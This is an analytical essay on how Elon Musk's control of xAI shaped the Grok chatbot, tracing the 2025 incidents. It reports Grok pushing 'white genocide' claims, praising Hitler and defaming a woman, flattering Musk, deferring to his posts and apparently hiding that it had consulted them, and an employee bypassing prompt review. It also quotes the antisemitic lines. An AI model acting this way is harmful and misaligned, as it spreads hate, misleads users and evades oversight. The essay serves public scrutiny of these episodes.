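# Elon Musk's interventions in Grok as evidence of how one owner shapes an AI's values

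## Who controls Grok and how its answers can be changed

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. People use it in its own app and on X, the social network that Musk bought as Twitter in 2022, where it replies publicly to anyone who tags its account. During 2025, Grok's instructions changed several times in ways that matched Musk's opinions or complaints, and some of the answers that followed, including praise for Hitler, drew worldwide attention. Researchers and journalists have since treated these episodes as evidence of how far one owner can shape what a widely used AI tells people and, perhaps, what it favours. Judging this requires knowing how much power Musk has over xAI and how anyone there can change Grok's answers.

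### Ownership and votes

Musk launched xAI as a competitor to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He has spent heavily on computing to train its models (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that the same party controlled buyer and seller. The voting figures below describe SpaceX in 2026, but the best-known changes to Grok date from 2025, when xAI was still a separate private company. The accounting treatment is decent evidence that Musk controlled xAI then too, though it doesn't show what percentage of the votes he held.

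The share offering on 12 June 2026 raised $75 billion, a US record, and valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). By then xAI was called SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk posted that it would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) attributes the change to President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Later that month, Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, described a business programme under the new name.

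SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten, and Musk holds most of them. According to the prospectus, Musk would have 82.4% of all votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Fortune (2026) reported 85% in May, using an earlier filing from before the new shares diluted Musk's holding.

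On these terms, nobody inside the company could overrule Musk. Class B holders, voting on their own, elect 51% of the directors, and the investor association CII (2026) noted in a letter to SpaceX that they keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk fills the other seats through his majority of the combined vote. Only the Class B holders can remove him from the board or from the posts of chief executive and chairman, so he in effect controls any vote on his own dismissal. Stock exchange rules normally require a majority of independent directors, but a company under one holder's control may opt out of such rules, and SpaceX told investors that it intends to use some of the exemptions.

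Ordinary shareholders have little recourse. They need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. To put a proposal to a shareholder vote, they must hold the same stake for six months and solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so the sponsors of any proposal would have to solicit Musk.

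This makes Musk a sole controller, meaning one person who can decide how a developer's AI behaves and whom nobody inside the company can overrule, though courts and regulators keep their powers. Musk would keep this control even if his judgment changed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (2026) also raises the question of succession: Musk was 54 when it appeared in June, and if he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold the Class B shares.

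However, voting control is not evidence of who made a particular change to Grok. Musk can order an edit, but an employee can also make one unasked, to please Musk or by mistake. An owner intervention is a change that someone makes on the owner's order or to meet the owner's stated wish, and each one needs its own proof.

### Where an owner can intervene

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of text plausibly. Grok's owner can change its answers in four places.

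The deepest way to change Grok's answers is through training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that stay the same from one conversation to the next. xAI can shift them by choosing different texts for the training data, or in post-training, when human or automated ratings teach the model how to answer. If the raters reward answers that dismiss a certain newspaper, the model will tend to dismiss that newspaper in every product that runs on those weights. Training is slower and more expensive than the other methods. Training a leading model from scratch takes months and a great deal of money, while another round of post-training takes more like days or weeks and costs far less. The effects are also hard to control, since ratings on one topic can shift answers on others. Outsiders see very little of this process. SpaceXAI's public code page includes an open release of Grok-1,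 an early model, but even someone who has the weights cannot tell by reading them what opinion the model will give on immigration, and the company keeps the ratings private.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. The model processes these instructions with each question, so an edit takes minutes, costs almost nothing and affects every conversation in that product from then on. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), a study of how outsiders might detect political steering, identifies the system prompt as the practical, low-effort way to attempt it and cites the Grok controversy as its example.

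The system prompt is in principle also the most open of the four places, because xAI publishes its prompts, but the published record has gaps. In July 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, noticed that xAI had partly blamed a run of antisemitic replies on a line of prompt text that appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Staff were posting the files by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the job. When *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) was published in September 2026, the newest version on SpaceXAI's page still dated from 18 November 2025. Either nobody had edited the prompts for ten months, which would be surprising for a product in active development, or the public copies were out of date. By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic, a rival developer, the only major lab that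 publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

Outsiders can detect an unannounced edit to a model's prompt. Kröger and Barkett put the same questions to a model several times before and after a possible change. They convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, average each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they shuffle the answers between the batches many times and count how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the originals did. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, they conclude that the prompt has changed. In a trial with Grok 4 and a long prompt from real use, the test got all 50 cases right, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 without. However, the researchers had made the alterations themselves, and the method assumes that the underlying model stays the same. On a live product, an auditor could conclude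 from a positive result that something had changed, but not what it was or who wanted it.

Retrieval is the step in which a model searches the web or X before it answers and takes pages from the results. An engineer can change the material used for an answer by changing which sites the search tool can return or how it ranks posts, without altering the model or its instructions. This probably takes hours or days and costs little, but it affects only questions that trigger a search. Users may see a list of sources, but not how the tool ranked the results or which pages it left out.

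An owner who posts a lot can also affect what Grok retrieves without anyone changing the software. In July 2025, xAI described one such case in a statement that Willison reproduces. When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", xAI said, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said on the topic "to align itself with the company". xAI addressed this retrieval problem by adding a line to the system prompt that required answers to come from independent analysis.

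The last place where Grok's answers can be changed is the product code, the ordinary software around the model. It determines which model receives a question, which prompt precedes it, whether a search runs and whether a filter stops the answer. It also contains modes that users can switch on. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's warning to investors about an "Unhinged" voice mode, which is designed to give less reserved answers. A code change takes programmers anywhere from an hour to several weeks, and can affect a single button or every user.

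Outsiders mostly have to infer such changes from behaviour. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) gives an example from Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson noticed that readers' corrections were waiting weeks for review. They collected 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any of them in the previous three months. xAI had not announced that reviews had stopped. The researchers dated the halt to about 24 April 2026 but could not establish why it happened or whether Musk was involved.

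### One question followed through

Suppose a user of the Grok app asks whether abortion should be legal, and Grok's post-training rewarded answers that set out the main positions without taking a side. The model's weights would then dispose it to answer that way, before anything else influences the response.

The product code picks a model and puts the system prompt in front of the question. Adding one sentence to that prompt can change the answer. In one of Kröger and Barkett's sample pairs, the neutral prompt is a single sentence that casts the model as a helpful assistant. The biased prompt adds a second sentence that makes the model a Christian as well, convinced that Jesus was divine and that Scripture is true. The added sentence does not mention abortion, but when asked about it, the model now produces what such a person would plausibly write. An answer that would have begun with the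 range of opinion may instead begin with the sanctity of life.

Retrieval can then enlarge the difference. The model might search for arguments about abortion law under the neutral prompt and for church teaching under the other, and the pages it finds will tilt the answer further. Even if the prompt stays neutral, the sources alone could tilt the answer if the search tool favours posts from certain accounts. Finally, the code passes the text to the user unless a filter blocks it.

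If xAI deletes the added line, the next user gets the old kind of answer, because the weights never changed. To get the Christian answer without the line, xAI would have to collect or generate examples of it, reward them and train the model again. The change would affect every product that uses those weights, and quite possibly answers about contraception or school prayer that nobody at xAI had considered.

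### The products that carry the name

"Grok" is several products, and studies of its politics do not all test the same one. The @grok account on X replies publicly to people's posts, using the surrounding thread and other posts as context. On the Grok app and website, users have private conversations and can choose modes and searches. Each product has its own instructions. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes separate template files for the chat assistant, search summaries and a feature called "Grok Explain". An edit to the reply account's prompt can therefore leave the app unchanged.

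The API lets developers and researchers query a model directly, without the consumer app. Researchers can write their own system prompt or omit it, usually do without search, and ask thousands of questions cheaply. A slant that appears under those conditions probably comes from the model's weights, though nobody outside xAI can rule out that the company adds instructions of its own. Neutral answers from the API are much weaker evidence that the reply account is neutral, because a prompt or search results could introduce a slant there.

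It is no longer certain who makes the models behind Grok Bot, an app launched in August whose agents carry out tasks on computers of their own. On 7 October 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task", and named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 along with Midjourney and Suno, which make models for images and music. Constantin reports that the announcement concerned Grok Bot. Musk did not specify which tasks would go to which model. His wording could cover other products, but it does not show that the reply account, the ordinary app or the API run on anything except xAI's own models. When a task goes to Claude, xAI still controls the prompt, the sources and the code, but Anthropic controls the model's training.

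### Answers and values

A model's values are what it consistently favours across wordings, topics and instructions. Its answers can change without any change in those values, as the deleted line in the abortion example illustrates. One can test for them by rewording the question, moving to a related topic, removing the system prompt and turning off search. A slant that persists through all these changes may reflect one of the model's values.

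Varying the topic alone is not enough, as another of Kröger and Barkett's experiments helps to explain. They prompted models to act as believers in a conspiracy theory, such as that Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and to let the belief influence their answers without mentioning it. They then asked general political questions unrelated to the theory. The test still detected 61 or 62 of the 62 altered prompts, depending on the model. So one passage added to a prompt can affect answers well beyond its own subject while the weights stay fixed. The test detects any shift in the answers, whether in style or opinion, and Kröger and Barkett leave open whether anyone can reliably steer a model into a coherent ideological stance.

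Whether a slant comes from the prompt or from training may matter little to users, because a slanted prompt left in place for a year will mislead them about as much as a slanted model would. The difference matters more for judging what the owner has achieved. The owner or a successor can reverse a prompt in minutes, while a trained-in preference may persist into products and uses that nobody has checked.

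Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions fall between the two. According to xAI, the model was looking for its maker's position in order to adopt it, and its answer would then depend on what Musk had posted. If that tendency held across topics and prompts, deference to the owner would count as one of the model's values, even though the particular opinions it adopted would not.

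## The incidents of 2025

Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts were one of five episodes in 2025 in which Grok's answers or instructions favoured Musk, took up a subject he had been pressing, or followed a change he had announced. xAI never said that Musk had ordered any of the changes. Its explanations included an overeager employee, old code and manipulation by users. Outsiders know about the episodes mostly from screenshots and from reporters who put the same questions to Grok. xAI deleted many of the replies, so a screenshot is sometimes the only record.

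### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February, and within days users were posting answers that embarrassed its maker. When somebody asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok put Donald Trump first, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). It also named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Staff dealt with the first problem by adding a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent repair once they had found the cause.

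On 23 February users reported an instruction for Grok's searches, which Grok had repeated to them. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quotes it as telling the model to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction did not dictate an opinion of Musk, but it excluded sources that could support an unfavourable one. As a result, according to PolitiFact, Grok would not name him.

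xAI withdrew the line once users had complained. Grok 3 was about a week old, so the line had probably been in force for a few days at most, though xAI gave no dates. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, confirmed the edit on X. An employee "pushed the change because they thought it would help", he wrote, and it was "obviously not in line with our values". He later added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

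It is less clear how the edit got through. The Decoder reports that reviewers missed it before a larger update went out. But Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a since-deleted post by Babuschkin saying the employee acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Both could be true if the employee included the edit in a batch without telling anyone and reviewers approved the whole batch. Either way, one employee could decide which sources Grok used about the company's owner, and xAI removed the line only after users found it.

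Babuschkin also argued that the episode was evidence of xAI's openness, because users could read the prompt. The Decoder objected that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that this instruction only kept the text from accidentally appearing in ordinary replies.

On 13 April, after the line was removed, The Decoder's reporter again asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. Both now replied that this was difficult to determine, even when the question was rephrased. Their answers also raised doubts about what counts as misinformation, an argument Musk makes himself. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected the cause was further training or some other control on the company's servers. When someone called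 for transparency about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

However, the evidence for a lasting change is weak. It comes from one reporter's tests, and in May AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) quoted a recent reply in which Grok wrote that the evidence "leans toward Musk" as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Perhaps xAI softened the answer and a later update reversed the change, or perhaps the answer varied with the product and the wording of the question.

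Nobody has produced an order from Musk for the February edit, and there may not have been one. An employee who thought it would help to hide criticism of the owner could have made the edit without being told to.

### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply account on X. xAI wrote in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not publish the wording of the change.

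The closest thing to a copy of the prompt is a text that Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, obtained by asking Grok. Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* reports that this supposed prompt instructed the model to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", to treat attacks on farms and the anti-apartheid chant "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated, and to work this view into its replies "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made the text up. Language models often invent a plausible document when asked for one, and Grok could have drawn on users' posts and news reports about its own behaviour, which its replies that day were already citing.

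Colin Fraser, a data scientist who works on trust and safety at Meta, thought that the text was invented but described roughly what had happened. Grok had mentioned a "Post Analysis" several times. Fraser guessed that a second model, hidden from users, was searching the web and X, writing this analysis and passing it to Grok, and that somebody had given the political instruction to that second model. If so, asking Grok for its own prompt would not reveal the instruction. xAI's statement, which came later, places the change in the reply bot's prompt. This weakens Fraser's guess but doesn't rule it out, because the company may have used "prompt" loosely for everything its software passes to the model.

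The replies were strange mainly because the questions had nothing to do with South Africa. When a baseball podcast asked for the Orioles player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes. It also raised the subject after briefly answering a question about how often HBO had changed its name, and when users asked about a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. In some replies it called the issue complex or disputed, while in others it said it had instructions to treat a “white genocide” as real.

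A South African court and independent experts have rejected the claim that white South Africans are victims of genocide. Musk, who grew up in the country, had been promoting the claim for months, according to CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The subject was also in the news because the United States had admitted a group of Afrikaners as refugees two days before the edit.

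CNBC got similar replies from several accounts, which makes it unlikely that users had forged the screenshots. But in one question, CNBC asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to discuss "white genocide", which introduced the topic. The replies to that question show whether Grok would claim to have instructions, and are little evidence of how often it raised the subject unasked.

xAI did not say when the episode ended, so it is uncertain how long the edit was live. 404 Media wrote of "a few hours" on Wednesday, and CNBC reported that users noticed the replies that afternoon. By Thursday morning, Grok's replies included denials that anyone had programmed it to promote such ideas. Counting from xAI's starting time, the episode lasted a little over a day at most.

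xAI posted its explanation on Thursday, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies and "core values". It also admitted that whoever made the edit had got round the review that prompt changes were supposed to pass. xAI restored the old prompt, and many of the replies disappeared from X.

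In the statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

Many accounts of the episode blame a "rogue employee", and Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* attributes the phrase to the company. The phrase is not in the company's statement, which mentions employees only in the promise to stop them from skipping review. VentureBeat quotes it from one of Grok's replies. Grok's replies about who was responsible are weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, it cannot see who edits its instructions. On Wednesday it told CNBC that the instruction probably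 reflected Musk's influence, but soon afterwards, when a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, it replied that it highly doubted it.

xAI never publicly named the person responsible or explained how that person had avoided the review. Nor did it say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

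Another Grok answer that week may or may not belong to the same episode. On Thursday 15 May a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave a figure of about six million, attributed it to mainstream sources, and added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", since numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that the same reply condemned the genocide. The Independent (2025) notes that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes gross minimisation of the number of victims.

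The next day, Grok's explanation for its answer about the Holocaust was that the edit of 14 May had led it to question mainstream narratives. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* treats this as the company's explanation, as does the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress sent to Musk in July. The letter cites the xAI statement that promised new checks, but that statement, as VentureBeat prints it, does not mention the Holocaust. On 19 May, The Decoder reported that xAI had still not said whether the edit and the answer were connected.

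The connection is still plausible. If the edit included a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts, as Grok claimed, the model could have applied it to a subject the editor never had in mind. But Grok gave the answer on Thursday, when CNBC found the South Africa replies already gone, so either the repair was incomplete or the doubt had another source. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream scholarship.

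### July: the new prompt lines and the posts of 8 July

In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after disliking its answer about political violence, and he promised to change it. On 4 July he wrote on X, "We have improved @Grok significantly," and added that users would notice a difference.

Soon afterwards, the published prompt included new instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the edit to Sunday 6 July. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was made on Monday (*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025).

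The May prompt had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or the media, but Grok could still conclude that a newspaper was right. Hansen called the new version more aggressive, and its wording supports that description, because Grok now had to start by assuming that opinions in the media were slanted. One user reported that Grok had described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times test, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July.

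Of all the edits in 2025, these lines are the most likely to have been an intervention by Musk. He had publicly complained about Grok's reliance on the media and promised to fix it, and the new instruction closely matched his complaint. But there is no known record of who wrote the lines or who asked for them. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

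Another change followed within a day or two, and xAI described it only afterwards. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, the company updated software that prepares material for the reply account. The update brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that programmers no longer intend to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the three lines that xAI later singled out:

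- Grok should "tell it like it is" and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post had said.

xAI's account also included an instruction to be "maximally based", according to The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology*. "Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who disapproves.

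On 8 July Grok replied to a screenshot of a woman whom it identified as "Cindy Steinberg". It accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what this meant, Grok said that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question" (quoted by CBS News). In a longer answer, quoted by Maginative (2025), it described Hitler's methods, including camps, as effective.

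The accusation against the woman was false as well. NPR traced what seems to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods, and the X account that Grok had tagged appeared unrelated to her. Grok acknowledged the mistake several times but kept making antisemitic remarks about "Steinberg", sometimes in the same conversation. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. According to the letter from members of Congress, it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

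xAI says that the update was active for 16 hours. That would put its end at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, early evening on the East Coast, which agrees with the press reports. Grok stopped posting text and for a while produced only images, and then those stopped too. The private chat kept working throughout, as Gold reports, so the shutdown covered only the public account. xAI switched that account back on when it published its apology on Saturday 12 July.

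xAI's explanation changed twice in five days, from the training to the users and then to the software around the model. On Tuesday evening the company wrote that it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok could post it, and it thanked users for helping it see where "training could be improved". On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. In Saturday's apology, xAI blamed the updated code and called the problem "independent of the underlying language model".

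In the last and most detailed version, xAI says it found the three lines through "ablations", tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether the fault is still there. According to xAI, the demand for engaging replies led Grok to set aside its "core values", and the instruction to match the tone of a post made it reinforce whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech. xAI did not publish the tests.

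Critics objected that Grok had needed little provocation. Engadget wrote that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The order of events in CBS News's report also suggests this, since Grok brought up the surname before anyone asked about it, and the question that produced the Hitler answer came later. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, accepted that users can prompt a model into writing such posts but did not think this explained all of them. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the prompt. Relying on one line to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

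Messing spoke before the apology and was referring to the published prompt line about politically incorrect claims. The old instructions that xAI later disclosed explain more than that line does. Users noticed that Grok seemed to be taking its information from far-right troll accounts, and a model instructed to copy the tone of what it reads would copy theirs. This could even explain the remark about the surname, if the catchphrase was already in the posts Grok was processing. It is harder to believe that users supplied the trope each of the more than 100 times Grok used it in an hour, although many people were certainly trying to by then. Messing's wider point still holds after the apology. A model trained to be firmly averse to praising Hitler should not lose that aversion because it is instructed to be engaging.

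Press accounts sometimes confuse the published line on politically incorrect claims with the old line about offending the politically correct. xAI removed the published line on Tuesday, but its apology blamed the old one, which is missing from the published history. xAI soon restored the permission to be politically incorrect, keeping the policy that Musk's announcement introduced but tightening it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt again told Grok not to avoid such claims, as long as it could support them with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The revision also told Grok to assume that X users, as well as the media, are biased, and let it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a fixed format on subjective political questions.

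xAI has not said who wrote the old instructions, when they had last been in use, or whether the update that revived them was part of the improvement Musk had announced three days earlier. The members of Congress asked whether tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before the release and, if so, why xAI went ahead.

### July: Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, while the public reply account was still silent, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* recounts. This time nobody found an edit to complain about. The behaviour came with the new model.

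Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning and searches before it answers, and users noticed Musk's name in these summaries. Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist, asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Grok displayed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". According to Gizmodo, it consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

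In *Grok* (2025), Willison reported getting the same result on his first attempt. The model wrote that it had no personal opinions, searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It again answered "Israel". Other users saw such searches when they asked about abortion, immigration or the First Amendment, but not when they asked which type of mango is best, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

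The behaviour was not consistent. One user who put the same question to Grok 4 saw it search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". The wording also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments on each side, despite the demand for one word. Nobody reported how often Grok searched for Musk over a large number of trials, so the published cases show that the tendency existed but not how strong it was.

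Willison doubted that anyone had told Grok to do this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when asked, and neither that text nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", which should have led Grok away from relying on one man's posts. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so often searched for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. He thought there was "a good chance" that this was unintended.

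The dispute over Tufekci's text in May had shown that a prompt recited by a model is weak evidence. One user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, could not get it to reveal its prompt, although Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. Willison's reading nevertheless fits what xAI did next. In a comment added to the prompt by 13 July, the company wrote that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". If a hidden instruction had been the cause, xAI could have deleted it and would have had no reason to work on the model.

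Willison's argument does not rule out an influence from training. Raters might have rewarded answers that agreed with the company, deliberately or not, and this would not appear in the prompt. xAI had not released a Grok 4 system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

On 15 July xAI published its explanation of the searches and added the line about independent analysis. That line also ruled out answers drawn from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A separate edit dealt with an after-effect of the previous week's incident. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the reply account and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), in *xAI*, records that for questions about its own identity, the company now instructed Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot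 be trusted" and that it should rely on what it already knew.

xAI edited the prompt within a week of the release. Neither Willison nor The Decoder gives a date for the promised fix to the model itself. Until xAI made that fix, the tendency to consult Musk would have remained in the weights, suppressed by a line in the prompt.

### November: praise for Musk

Around 20 November, users found that Grok would rank Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James in a "holistic" sense, on the grounds that working 80 to 100 hours a week takes relentless grit. It picked him over Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*, and predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed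 embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok also rated him smarter than Einstein, morally superior to Jesus Christ and "a better communist than Joseph Stalin".

It is not known what had changed, if anything. Engadget observed that the praise began within days of an update to Grok 4.1, but a new model brings new weights and often a new prompt, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which was responsible. Grok may also have been flattering Musk before the update, and people only then began to test how far it would go.

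Musk responded on 20 November that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things" about him, and added a crude joke at his own expense. Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model says something its developer tried to prevent. xAI replied to Engadget's questions about the deleted posts only with the words "Legacy Media Lies".

The Daily Beast (2025) replied that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok seemed to praise Musk unprompted. Engadget also could not see what was adversarial about such simple questions. Musk's claim of adversarial prompting is reasonable for some of the examples. Once the joke had spread, people were competing for the most absurd comparison, and a question about Musk and Stalin as communists invites a silly answer. People also shared the funniest results, and nobody counted how often Grok chose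 somebody else. But his claim doesn't explain why a user who asks for the single greatest person in modern history gets Musk's name, since that question doesn't mention him.

The praise went on for perhaps two days. xAI deleted many of the posts, and after Musk's explanation at least one user got a milder answer, which still placed Musk's intelligence "among the top 10 minds in history". MobileSyrup (2025) reports that the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev, in a post dated 21 November, showed Grok naming Musk the greatest person in history and adding that "No one else matches that impact in our era". Suzdaltsev may have asked the question before Musk gave his explanation, so the post does not prove that the behaviour continued after it.

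After the May and July incidents, xAI named a cause and described a fix. In November it offered only Musk's post about manipulation, which did not explain why open-ended questions produced the same praise.

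## Four readings of the incidents

xAI's explanations leave open why so many changes to Grok agreed with what Musk was saying at the time. Observers have made sense of the pattern in four ways. On the imposition reading, Musk used his control of xAI to make Grok voice his opinions, and the public saw only the attempts that went wrong. On the correction reading, xAI was removing a left-wing slant that language models absorb from their training text, and it made mistakes that it admitted and repaired. The weak-control reading starts from the many times Grok contradicted Musk and treats the incidents as failed steering. On the developer-power reading, every AI company decides what its model favours, and xAI is only clumsier and more visible. Few people hold just one of these, and Musk's own remarks support at least three.

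### Imposition

The technology writer Mike Masnick made the charge most bluntly in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), where he called Grok "artificial ideology with a very human puppet master". His main evidence was Grok 4's habit of searching for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. He saw the same purpose in X, which he said boosts Musk's posts and suppresses Musk's critics. Masnick overstates how secret the searches were, since users found them in a summary that Grok displayed. But he also cites Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who noticed Grok trying to hide that it had looked at Musk's posts first.

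A better case began when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok then answered the same question with "low fertility rates", as New England Public Media (2025) recounts. Falling birth rates are a favourite worry of Musk's, and not an obvious choice even for a conservative source. One changed answer would normally be weak evidence, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but this change came after Musk had complained and promised a fix, and the new answer matched his own opinion. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times analysis, also reports that xAI sometimes changed Grok directly in response to Musk's complaints.

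Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, predicted in February 2025 that Musk would use Grok to manipulate what people think. He was reacting partly to a screenshot Musk had posted, in which Grok gave a very hostile opinion of The Information, a technology news site. By May, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, Marcus suspected that Musk might have faked the screenshot. "If he couldn't bend Grok to his will then," he wrote, "he has presumably continued to try." Marcus was inferring this, as he had no evidence of what happened inside xAI between February and May. He argued that an owner who wants to control an AI's views and has the power to do so will keep trying, so the public incidents are probably a small part of the effort.

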